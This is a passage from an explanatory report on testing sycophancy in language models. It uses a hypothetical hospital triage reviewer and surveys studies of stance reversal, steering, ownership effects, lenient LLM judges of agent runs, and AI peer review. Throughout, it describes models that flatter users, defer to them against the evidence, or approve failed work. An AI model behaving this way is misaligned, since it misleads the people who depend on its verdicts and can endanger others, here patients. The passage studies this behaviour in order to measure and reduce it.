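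On books and films, by contrast, the model had a stable preference for books. It agreed 90% of the time when the user said books were better, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred films. A tester who tried only the first prompt could have mistaken this preference for sycophancy. The same mistake is possible at the hospital, where a model that agrees with a keen manager on 90% of files may simply favour release. The tester can distinguish the two only by also running the reversed prompt.

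The 93% agreement rate depended heavily on the prompt, which cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation and asked for its genuine opinion rather than a balanced analysis. On the same topics, agreement fell to 5% with a neutral prompt and to 2% with one that asked for an expert's honest assessment. All three prompts asked for a yes or no, so a fixed habit of saying yes can't explain the result. Because framing has such a large effect, a tester who reverses the stance under one framing learns only how the model behaves under that framing.

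Buchan then tried to remove the sycophancy by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. The vector was the average activity before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. At the strongest setting that still gave coherent replies, agreement on the seven topics fell to 9%. Agreement with true statements also fell, by about 20%, and the model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. A test that used only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of those.

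Steering did more damage without the casual framing. Under the neutral prompt, steering at half the strength cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports a more hopeful result from steering with separate vectors for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the false-claim vector changed the rate of agreement with false claims by about 17 percentage points, averaged over layers. The largest side effect on the other two behaviours averaged 1 point.

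Part of the difference may come from which layer the researchers steered. In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Buchan steered at layer 8. But steering at layer 16 had the same side effect, and selective steering also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Buchan's model. The more likely cause is that Buchan's vector pooled every kind of agreement, so it couldn't target only the unwanted kind.

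Steering was less selective on questions that people commonly get wrong, where it changed agreement with false claims 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours. A developer who has made a reviewer model less sycophantic should therefore also test it on good files that a manager rightly wants approved. If approvals fall there too, the developer has probably just made the model disagree more.

### What else has to match

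The two prompts should differ only in the direction of the user's view. This is hard to achieve because people tend to express support and doubt in different ways. A manager who wants to launch might write "We're certain it's ready", while one who doesn't might write "I have some worries". These prompts differ in pronoun and confidence as well as stance.

The way a user's opinion is phrased can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong opinion in 21 phrasings. The most damaging phrasing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy to 28%, 29 points below the level with no opinion. The next most damaging phrasing credited the wrong answer to an expert in the area and lowered accuracy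 by 16 points. An opinion that the user was "not very sure" about had the least effect.

Whether the user claimed to be an expert in the subject, an expert in something else or not an expert made little difference, changing average accuracy by at most 2 points. Similarly, De Marez and colleagues found that outside experts had the most influence and users' credentials alone had almost none.

Seo and colleagues caution that "What do we think?" may change the task, because a model could take it as a scene to continue rather than a question to answer. Either way, the hospital needs the two managers' messages to differ only in stance. If one manager writes "we", the other must too, and "I'm certain it's ready" needs to be paired with "I'm certain it isn't ready".

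The tester should also score good and bad files separately, because a single flip rate would combine helpful changes of answer with harmful ones. At the hospital, a model that gives way to a worried manager will give a better verdict if the file is bad but a worse one if it is good. In Seo and colleagues' study, averaged across topics, wrong opinions overturned 19.5% of the answers that models had first got right, while right opinions corrected 52.8% of the answers they had first got wrong.

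Some changes in a model's answer don't move it towards the user's view. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model had already got wrong, the model switched to the right answer 9.6% of the time. The hospital could roughly estimate how often verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the stance by repeatedly running the prompt unchanged, or with an irrelevant remark in place of the opinion.

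Praise needs its own score, separate from the verdict. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, the vector for praise was almost unrelated to either kind of agreement at every depth, and steering it changed agreement only slightly in most tests. A reply may congratulate the launch team on its hard work and then refuse the release. A grader who scores how positive the reply sounds would record a shift in the manager's favour, although the verdict hadn't changed.

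### When the user's opinion is evidence

Bhalla and Gligorić argue that their suggestions add no facts or arguments, so any shift must be a response to pressure. But an informed person's opinion can be evidence, as the worry of the head of paediatrics was in the earlier example.

Bayes' rule says how much such an opinion should count:

odds of safety after hearing the stance = odds before × *P*(stance | safe) / *P*(stance | unsafe)

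Suppose the file supports a probability of 0.88 that the system is safe, or odds of about 7.3 to 1. Suppose also that the manager is an optimist who would favour releasing 90% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. The manager's support multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability to 0.92. The manager's opposition multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and lowers the probability to 0.65.

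If release requires a probability of 0.9, a rational reviewer should approve the file when this manager is in favour and reject it when the manager is opposed. The stance effect on that file is as large as possible, but none of it is sycophancy. The two stances also shouldn't have equal effects, because an optimist's objection is more surprising than their support. If the manager would want a release regardless of the system's state, the ratio is 1 and the verdict shouldn't change.

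In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate rational updating from deference by adding a third person. They asked models for probabilities about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of someone identified only by a first name, or the same opinion from the user. They estimated sycophancy as the extra shift in the model's answer, in log-odds, when the opinion came from the user rather than the third person.

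Controlling for the effect of a named stranger's opinion can reverse which of two models looks more sycophantic. Compared with prompts that gave no opinion, the user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini by 0.40 and Microsoft's Phi-4 by 0.29. The stranger's opinion alone moved GPT-4o mini by 0.32, so the extra shift for the user was only 0.08, against 0.20 for Phi-4. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model with reported shifts, the total shift was 1.16, and the stranger's opinion accounted for none of it.

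The comparison assumes that a stranger and the user are equally well informed. That is reasonable for a moral dilemma, but a hospital manager should know more about the triage system than a stranger called Emma, so a rational model would shift further toward the manager's view than toward Emma's. The comparison may also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues note that a user who mentions only one side's opinion may seem to share it, in which case the control condition already contains some sycophancy.

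They also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. They used a model's own estimates of how likely an outcome was, and how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome, to calculate the probability the model should have given after seeing the evidence. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already changed its probability too much in response to the evidence, and usually reduced the error when the change had been too small. Deferring to the user can therefore bring a model closer to the right probability by luck, without good reasoning.

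Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what researchers call factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions and attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The models changed their answers far more often in response to credible sources, such as experts and reference works, than in response to the user, and a source's influence grew with its stated record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

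The user had more influence than a neutral third party making the same unsupported claim. However, the models followed the user about as often when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer. This is evidence against the models tailoring their answers to please a user who will read them. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, since a habit learned in training by pleasing users could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

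When De Marez and colleagues offered a reward for choosing a particular answer, 33% of answers flipped, compared with fewer than 1% when the reward wasn't tied to an answer. These flips are hard to explain as a response to evidence, because such a reward gives no reason to think the answer is true and, if anything, should raise suspicion.

If deference and updating are connected, a model with a low stance effect may also fail to update on good evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus is much the safer reviewer by that measure, but when a credible source made the suggestion, it adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, even though the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. At the hospital, a reviewer that ignores the manager's enthusiasm might also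 ignore an engineer's report that the network fallback had failed.

Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy had the same drawback. They reduced the influence of credible sources as well as the user's, and the two reductions were correlated at 0.87 across the frontier models. Shapira and colleagues also zeroed the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophantic answers in two small open models. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed about the same.

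### Making the stance uninformative

Testers can avoid most of this difficulty by writing stances that carry no information about safety. Botas and colleagues could choose topics on which users have no private knowledge, but a hospital manager probably knows things about the triage system that aren't in the file.

The prompt can close that gap by stating that the manager has seen only the file. The manager can also express a wish instead of a belief, with a reason unrelated to safety. In one version, the manager wants to release on Monday because the board meets on Tuesday, and in the other, the manager wants to wait because the board meeting has moved to next month. Each wish is about as likely whether or not the system is safe, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and a rational reviewer should give the same verdict in both versions.

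In a stricter version, the prompt would state that a coin toss decided which side the manager has to argue. This makes the ratio exactly 1, but it also tells the model that the manager may not care about the outcome, so the model has much less reason to defer. A small stance effect in that condition would therefore be weak evidence about how the model treats a sincere manager.

The test also needs a pair of prompts in which the evidence changes. Bhalla and Gligorić checked this for their reasoning exercise by giving Claude Sonnet evidence for or against the claim in 100 debate questions. Its answers still responded to the evidence, even though the user's suggestions had almost stopped affecting them. The hospital could keep the manager's remark fixed and add a report that the network fallback had passed or failed its test. A reviewer that changes its verdict for the fallback report but not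 for the board meeting is using the file as it should. If it changes its verdict for neither, its steadiness when the user's stance is reversed is not evidence that it reviews well.

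## Does approval fall when the plan belongs to someone else?

A tester can present the triage release to a model in three ways, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The manager writes "Here is my plan for the release", "Here is a colleague's plan for the release" or "Here is a plan for the release". The ownership effect is the approval rate for "my plan" minus the rate for "a colleague's plan". If approval barely falls for a colleague's plan, something other than agreement with the user must explain the approval.

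In the available studies, approval usually falls a little or not at all when the idea belongs to someone other than the user. Small open models adopted a user's wrong answer 14 to 19 percentage points more often on average than a stranger's, but they still adopted the stranger's in almost half of cases. Three recent commercial models were about as lenient on average when a moral dispute involved "Person A" as when it involved the user.

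### Settling a bet

Ben Natan and Tsur had models settle bets to test whether it mattered whose answer was being judged. They used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, such as 24 and 12 for the number of ribs in the human body.

In the control condition, two of the user's friends had a bet. One friend gave the right answer, the other gave the wrong one, and the model had to reply "First friend" or "Second friend". Each question ran 50 times with the right answer first and 50 times with it second, for 10,000 replies per model.

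In the main test, the bet was between the user and a friend, and the model had to reply "You" or "Friend". The user was right in half of the prompts and spoke first in half, which made four versions of each question and 20,000 replies per model.

This balance keeps a model's factual errors from looking like favouritism. If a model's answer for the number of human ribs is 12, it will award the bet to whoever said 12, which is the user exactly as often as the friend. A model that favours neither person should therefore name the user as the winner in 50% of replies, however many questions it gets wrong.

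In the control, where the user was not part of the bet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large favoured the friend who spoke last, deviating from an even split by 6.95% and 3.11% respectively. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed no significant bias. When the user was part of the bet, all four models favoured the last answer to some extent.

| How often the model named the user as winner (50% is even-handed) | User spoke first | User spoke last | Average |
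|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 61.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 54.9% | 53.0% |
| Mistral Large | 42.5% | 48.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.8% | 44.4% | 43.1% |

A tester would have found almost no favouritism towards the user in Gemini if the user always spoke first, but more than 11 points of it if the user always spoke last. Speaking last raised a mistaken user's chance of winning from 12.5% to 23.9%, and a correct user's from 89% to 99%. Simply adding the bias towards the user to the bias towards the last speaker explains these figures about as well as Ben Natan and Tsur's comparison to waves that amplify each other.

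Claude and Mistral overcorrected. Claude named the user as winner in only 3% of bets the user should have lost, but failed to do so in 17% of bets the user should have won. Mistral's figures were 6% and 15%. Ben Natan and Tsur call this overcorrection "moral remorse" and speculate that training for fairness makes some models protect a third party who would otherwise lose.

They then removed the bet. The user reported one person's answer and asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?", and the model had to reply yes or no. Claude and Mistral stopped favouring the friend. All four models tended to say yes more often to "Am I right?", though the difference was not significant in every case.

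That fits the idea that the model overcorrects when a friend would lose, but besides changing the stakes, the follow-up put one answer in the prompt instead of two and changed the permitted replies from "You" and "Friend" to "Yes" and "No". A model biased toward the word "Friend" would produce the same reversal. Replacing "had a bet" with "disagreed" would show whether the stakes matter, and asking for the right answer instead of the winner would rule out a bias toward one of the reply words.

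The sample is also smaller than it looks. Ben Natan and Tsur set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so a model's 50 replies to one prompt should be nearly identical. The main test had only 400 different prompts per model, and Gemini's lean of 6 points amounts to about 24 prompts.

To tell overconfident approval apart from agreement with the user, the hospital would do better to ask "Is my plan ready?" and "Is my colleague's plan ready?" than to copy this design. A model that approves everything can say yes to both. Copying the design would mean asking, "I say we should release the system and my colleague says we should wait. Who is right?" The hospital would need to vary who is mentioned first and who holds which view, and add a control in which both people are colleagues. Even then, the model could side with only one person, so Model A, which approves nearly every bad file,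 could look perfectly even-handed.

The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results for the same model, so developers can't infer one result from the other. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, scored Google's small Gemma-2-2B on the Syco-Bench benchmark, where positive numbers mean favour towards the user. The model scored −0.28 when it had to pick a side between the user and a friend, but 0.53 when it judged the user's ideas against another person's. After one kind of training meant to reduce sycophancy, the scores were 0.70 and −0.04, respectively.

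### A wrong answer from a stranger

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models, most with about 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice exam questions along with somebody's wrong answer. They presented the answer as either the user's belief ("I believe") or someone else's ("they believe"). They also varied the claimed expertise of the person who held the belief, who might be a researcher in quantum computing.

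| Expertise claimed for the person | Adopted the user's wrong answer | Adopted a stranger's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62.8% | 43.5% | 19.3 points |
| Intermediate | 60.9% | 46.2% | 14.6 points |
| Advanced | 62.3% | 48.1% | 14.2 points |

These figures are averages over the seven models, and every model followed the user more often than the stranger at every level. The gap is much clearer than the small one Dubois and colleagues found between "I believe" and "the user believes", but both of those phrases attribute the view to the user.

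Models also choose wrong answers unprompted, so some agreement with the stranger would have happened anyway. Qwen2.5 7B chose a beginner's wrong answer 23% of the time when the beginner was a stranger. It chose the other two wrong answers 16% of the time in total, or about 8% each, so around 15 of the 23 percentage points probably came from the stranger's opinion.

Wang and colleagues conclude that claimed expertise has almost no influence, which is true for users but not, in some models, for strangers. Llama 3.1 8B followed advanced strangers 35% of the time and beginners 24%, while Qwen followed them 34% and 23% of the time. When the person was the user, both models followed advanced users slightly less often than beginners.

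These two models therefore gave a stranger's opinion more weight when the stranger was better qualified, but gave the user's opinion about the same weight whatever the user's qualifications. The first pattern is roughly how they should treat evidence. The second suggests at least some of the extra agreement with users was deference, although the models were small and the third-person prompts used only one sentence pattern.

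Wang and colleagues also found that, from about layer 24 of Llama's 32 layers, a first-person opinion changed the model's internal state sooner and more strongly than a third-person one. Their causal test swapped internal states between prompts with an opinion and prompts without one. It showed that late layers matter for agreement, but it did not isolate the effect of the pronoun.

A colleague's plan is therefore not a neutral condition. De Marez and colleagues found that a random person's endorsement flipped about as many answers as a very confident user's. If a model deferred as heavily to the colleague as to the manager, the ownership effect would be zero, and only the plan with no named owner would reveal the deference.

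### Both sides of a quarrel

Moral disputes are closer to the hospital's problem than exam questions are, because the model has to judge what someone did or wants to do. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers had done nothing wrong, according to the community. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions in separate conversations, answering only whether the narrator was in the wrong.

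On average, the models absolved both narrators in 48% of disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. At the hospital, a model that behaved this way might tell the launch team it was right to press ahead and the safety team it was right to object.

Cheng and colleagues interpret this as affirming whichever side the user takes, but general leniency could produce the same figure. If a model absolved 70% of the people in these stories, regardless of who was asking and independently for each side, it would absolve both parties in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of disputes. When GPT-4o rewrote the stories, it may also have given some wrongdoers a better case than they had. A judge who reads only one side's account can reasonably absolve someone they would condemn after reading a fuller one.

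Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the narrator was no longer the user, which helps to separate these explanations. Their text describes an increase in double absolution, but the rates changed little. GPT-4o went from 40% to 35%, Llama 3 8B from 68% to 64% and Llama 3.3 70B from 67% to 68%. Most of the double absolution in these models therefore doesn't depend on the user being a party to the dispute and must come from leniency or from the slant of each account.

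The tone of longer replies changed much more. The share of disputes in which GPT-4o offered emotional validation to both sides fell from 69% to 29% in the third person, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 57% to 4%. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because a user asking about two strangers doesn't need comforting. But a hospital that judged its reviewer by warmth would conclude that the reviewer had improved a lot, even though its verdicts had barely changed.

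*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) directly compared newer models' verdicts on two versions of 200 Reddit posts whose top comment blamed the poster. A language model rewrote each post to be about "Person A", keeping every material fact and ending with the question "Did Person A act wrongly?" The tested models answered both the original and the rewrite, and an LLM judge decided which answer assigned less fault for the act.

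A pair scored 1 if the first-person answer was more lenient, 0 if the third-person answer was, and 0.5 if the verdicts matched. The average is therefore

score = 0.5 + (*f* − *t*)/2

where *f* is the share of pairs with the more lenient answer in the first person and *t* the share with the more lenient answer in the third. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means that leniency towards the user exceeded leniency towards Person A by 12 percentage points.

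A score of 0.5 can result from changes that cancel out. A model that was more lenient to the user in 30% of pairs and to Person A in another 30% would get the same score as one that never changed its verdict. The judge was also instructed to prefer "same" when unsure, which pulls scores towards 0.5. In one pair, the first-person answer said the poster was wrong to call a friend's opinion stupid, while the other answer said Person A had acted only "slightly wrongly" and defended much of Person A's position. The judge counted these verdicts as the same, a decision Isley and colleagues present as contestable.

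The Reddit format could also hide some favour towards the user. Replies on that forum often open with a blunt verdict, and a model may imitate them when a first-person post keeps the forum's usual question. The rewritten post lacks that question, so the model may be blunter in response to the first-person version, which could offset a tendency to side with the user.

Even if the ownership effect is as small as it appears, the models weren't necessarily strict. Isley and colleagues also tested them on about 1,900 posts whose top comment blamed the poster. The three frontier models clearly blamed the poster in about half of these, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 350. The other verdicts include mixed ones, and the top comment isn't necessarily correct. Human participants cleared the poster 27% of the time even on posts where both the comment and a model had assigned blame.

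Isley and colleagues found almost no ownership effect until they told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini to engage more receptively with the user's perspective. Claude's score then rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first answered normally and then rewrote the answer in a more receptive style, the scores stayed close to the originals, at 0.48 and 0.50. A hospital that wants a tactful reviewer should therefore get the model's verdict first and have the wording softened afterwards.

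### What else changes with the owner

Changing the plan's owner can change other parts of the prompt, which may also affect the answer. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used three models to simulate survey respondents, giving them the demographic profiles of American voters and questions from an election survey. On average, the models chose socially approved answers more often than real respondents did. Asking what "this respondent" would say, instead of what "you" think, brought Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini about a fifth closer to the human answers on this measure, but moved Llama 3.1 70B slightly further away.

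Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations. The third-person question may seem less like a test of the model's own values. It may also discourage sycophancy, because the model is predicting someone else's answer instead of giving the user its own opinion. Or the model may stop playing a character and start estimating how people of that kind usually answer. The new wording changes all of this at once, so they can't tell which explanation is right without varying the user's stance or the role-playing instruction separately.

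Another of their prompts included a promise that nobody would judge the answers, yet GPT-4.1 mini moved further towards the socially approved options. This is slight evidence against the first explanation, although the promise may have drawn attention to the possibility of being judged.

In moral disputes, the third person may have the opposite effect. "Did Person A act wrongly?" reads like an ethics exam question, while a rambling story about a friend reads like a real request. If a model judges more strictly in exams, it will be harsher on Person A, and the difference will look like favouritism towards the user. The hospital can reduce this risk by wording every version as an ordinary request, for example by writing "My colleague Sam wrote this plan" rather than "Person A wrote this plan".

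Predicting a verdict is also a different task from giving one. A model asked "Should the hospital release the system?" has to give its own judgement, whoever wrote the plan, while a model asked "Would our safety reviewer approve this?" has to predict the reviewer's. It might correctly predict that a careless reviewer would say yes even if its own recommendation would be no. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having their models answer the exam question themselves in both versions, so the survey result can't simply explain their result.

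Changing the owner can also change who is harmed. In the bet, a verdict for the user makes the friend lose. At the hospital, a wrong approval mostly harms patients, whether the manager or the colleague wrote the plan, so the overcorrection in Claude and Mistral may not occur there. A tester could check by running the manager's prompt with and without a sentence saying that approval would cancel a named colleague's project. If the model approves the plan less often with that sentence, it is responding to the colleague's loss, which the hospital may or may not want it to consider.

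Sympathy for the narrator may also affect approval. People who describe their own conduct tend to explain their motives and feelings, and a rewrite can weaken those explanations even if it keeps the facts. "I was exhausted" sounds more convincing than "Person A claims to have been exhausted". Isley and colleagues' instructions allowed the "claims" wording. That wording should have made the models harsher on Person A, so it can't explain the near-zero effect they found. ELEPHANT's reversed stories change both the narrator and the account, which makes sympathy harder to separate from content.

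The triage file can list the three working safeguards and the two incomplete ones in impersonal prose, and the tester can name the owner in a single line outside the file. If the tester instead asks the manager and the colleague to write their own summaries, the summaries will differ as well as the owners.

### Reading the results at the hospital

Suppose several models review 100 triage files that all deserve rejection, with only the owner's line changed.

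| Result (invented approvals out of 100) | My plan | A colleague's plan | No named owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves whoever owns the plan | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| Favours the user's plan | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Marks down a colleague's plan | 80 | 30 | 78 |
| Defers to any named owner | 80 | 78 | 30 |
| Overcorrects against the user | 40 | 70 | 55 |

If approval stays at 78 whether the plan belongs to a colleague or has no named owner, hiding the manager's name will have almost no effect. The model then has the same fault as Model A and needs the same remedies. Its ownership effect of 2 points could be noise in a sample of 100.

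If the model's approval rate is high for a colleague's plan but falls to 30 when nobody owns the plan, the model is giving weight to the fact that the plan has an owner. Removing names from the files would then prevent most of these mistakes, even though the ownership effect is again only 2 points. The hospital should first check that the owner's line doesn't contain real evidence, such as the fact that a safety engineer wrote the plan.

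Comparing approval of the manager's plan with approval of the colleague's can also mislead when the effect is large. A model that favours its user and a model that marks down colleagues can both have an ownership effect of 50 points. When no owner is named, the first approves 30 bad files and the second approves 78. Making files anonymous would therefore correct the first model's favouritism but lead the second to approve more of colleagues' bad plans. The second model might mark down colleagues' plans because it interprets a request to check someone else's work as a request to find faults.

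A hospital that tested only managers' own plans might choose the overcorrecting model, because it looks safest in that condition. The model would then approve 70 of the bad files that managers forward from colleagues. Its lower approval rate for "my plan" is evidence of better judgement only if it still approves the manager's good plans.

A manager may also own a plan without wanting it approved. They may have written the release plan months ago and now hope for a reason to delay, or they may badly want a colleague's plan to go ahead. The tester can separate ownership from preference with four prompts, in which the manager favours or opposes the release of either "my plan" or "a colleague's plan". If approval follows the manager's wish whoever owns the plan, the model is responding to the manager's stance. Authorship itself is affecting the verdict if approval stays higher for the manager's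 own plan than for a colleague's, even when the manager opposes release.

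## How much do models approve when no user is present?

The hospital could remove the manager from the review. Whenever the launch team updates the triage file, a program sends it to a model with fixed instructions and logs the verdict. Nobody states a preference or waits for an answer, so the false approval rate on these files measures residual approval directly.

Models approve a lot of bad work even when no user is present. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested 14 LLM judges (models that grade or accept the work of a person or another model) on recorded computer tasks, and the judges approved 22% to 66% of the failures. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 judges on a different set of recordings, and those judges approved 8% to 54% of the failures.

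Some pressure on the model can remain even when no user is present. A chat model receives the program's instructions where a user's message would normally go, and the file may contain arguments for release. But nobody in these prompts says which verdict they want.

### Judging computer tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, such as buying a phone case from a shop's website. A judge then reads a record of the agent's screenshots and actions to decide whether the agent did what it was asked. The hospital's reviewer has a similar job, because it must also compare a list of requirements with evidence that may cover only some of them.

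Andrade and colleagues used about 1,300 runs of agents on web and desktop tasks. Scripts checked the state of the website or computer to determine whether each task had been completed. By that standard, the agents completed 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. The judges chose between success, partial success and failure, and only "success" counted as approval. Their instructions were not to assume beforehand that the work was correct or incorrect.

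| Judge | Failed runs approved | Successful runs approved | Failed runs approved, two-step method | Successful runs approved, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 96% | 49% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 96% | 35% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 94% | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 86% | 13% | 85% |

Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias, although the prompt contains no opinion for the judge to agree with. Judges also approved failures by agents from other model families, so favoring their own output can't explain the bias. It persisted across 28 scoring formats, including some that shuffled the criteria or reworded the labels.

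Removing the middle option, which left only success and failure, raised the approval rate for failed web runs from 53% to 64%. A hospital that accepts only "yes" or "no" may therefore get more bad approvals than one that also allows "partly ready".

Taking a majority vote over several replies barely helped. On failed web runs, the judge gave the right verdict in only 48% of replies, and voting can't correct a mistake made more than half the time. Letting the judge reason at length helped somewhat more, lowering approvals of failed web runs to 45%.

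The two-step method in the table worked better. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people normally complete such a task. It then reads the whole run alongside that description. The judges could evidently describe much of what a successful run should contain, but often didn't apply this when they started with the whole run.

Some of the approvals lost this way may not have been deserved. An agent told to buy the cheapest product of some kind might buy the first search result without sorting by price. If that product happens to be the cheapest, the script records a success, but a judge using the two-step method may reject the run because the agent never checked. This rejection is an error if only the outcome matters, but not if approval requires evidence that the product was the cheapest.

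The two-step method also helped when a judge supervised a web agent and could send it back to fix mistakes. The agent's success rate rose from 45% to 54% with the method, but only to 46% without it. The hospital could likewise ask the model what a safe release of triage software requires, and only then show it the file. If the model lists testing on children and a plan for network failures, it should be more likely to notice that both are unfinished.

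### Work that looks finished

Sun and colleagues used people instead of scripts to label 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. An answer that the agent hadn't obtained or verified on the computer counted as a failure even if it was correct. The judges saw the agent's stated reasoning and actions, along with the last five screenshots.

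Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one among the strongest. Part of the imbalance arises because there were more failed runs (579) than successful ones (440), so a judge with the same error rate on both would make about 1.3 wrong approvals for every wrong rejection. But across all judges, the error rate was also more than twice as high on failed runs as on successful ones.

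| Judge | Failed runs approved | Successful runs approved | Failed runs approved, hard set | Successful runs approved, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 97.5% | 54.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 91.1% | 30.3% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 80.9% | 35.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 73.0% | 22.7% | 30.2% |

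Claude Opus 4.8 is close to balanced, wrongly approving 11.1% of failures and wrongly rejecting 8.9% of successes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are strict. GPT-5.2 made more than twice as many wrong rejections as wrong approvals, so LLM judges aren't always lenient.

The hard set contains 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators disagreed. Many are failures whose records look like completed tasks. The average judge got 52% of the runs right, and the best got 69.7%, about the same as a judge that rejected every run.

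Sun and colleagues chose these runs because they were difficult, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. They may be better evidence about the triage file, where three safeguards work and the other two could sound almost done. Across the whole benchmark, two-thirds of errors were incomplete tasks accepted as successes.

A better-designed judge can avoid many of these mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a redesigned judge wrongly approved 1% to 8% of failures, compared with more than 30% for earlier designs. One of the judge's design principles is to score how well the agent behaved separately from whether the task got done.

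### When bad work is rare

A lenient judge can look accurate if most of the work it sees is good. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge comments that other models had written on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the commenting models and found about 7.5% invalid, usually because the suggestion was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

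Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge that approved everything would have been right about 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

Combining the judges' decisions by majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges voted "invalid". This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught those without also rejecting other comments that every judge approved.

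They also used human-labelled examples to correct statistically for the judges' errors. The corrected estimates of each model's share of valid comments were accurate to within 1.2 percentage points, but they don't show which comments are wrong. The hospital needs a verdict on a particular file, so a veto would help it more, as long as some of the judges notice the problem.

### Peer review by a model alone

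Peer review is closer to the hospital's decision because a reviewer has to weigh an argument as well as check whether a task is finished. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The prompts included each conference's guidelines but no instruction to be lenient or harsh.

For 540 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2025, GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 out of 10. Human ratings rose with a paper's quality, but GPT-4o's hardly changed. It rated papers written without detectable machine help 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did on average. The gap was only 0.7 points in a sample of accepted papers, so weak papers benefited most. (Machine-assisted papers gained more from GPT-4o's reviews overall, but not among accepted papers.)

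The same model was much stricter in another role. Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave GPT-4o the existing reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which papers to accept. It accepted 19.1%, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The conference had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted.

A fixed habit of saying yes can't explain both results. They probably differ because reviews state a paper's flaws openly, while the paper presents the work in a good light. The answer also changed from a score to a decision. The hospital could test the first explanation by giving the model an engineer's critical assessment instead of the launch team's file. If approvals fell sharply, the model would be capable of rejecting the release but bad at finding the reasons by itself.

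More recent models differ widely. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using the versions that human reviewers had seen. The average score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from each of Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL.

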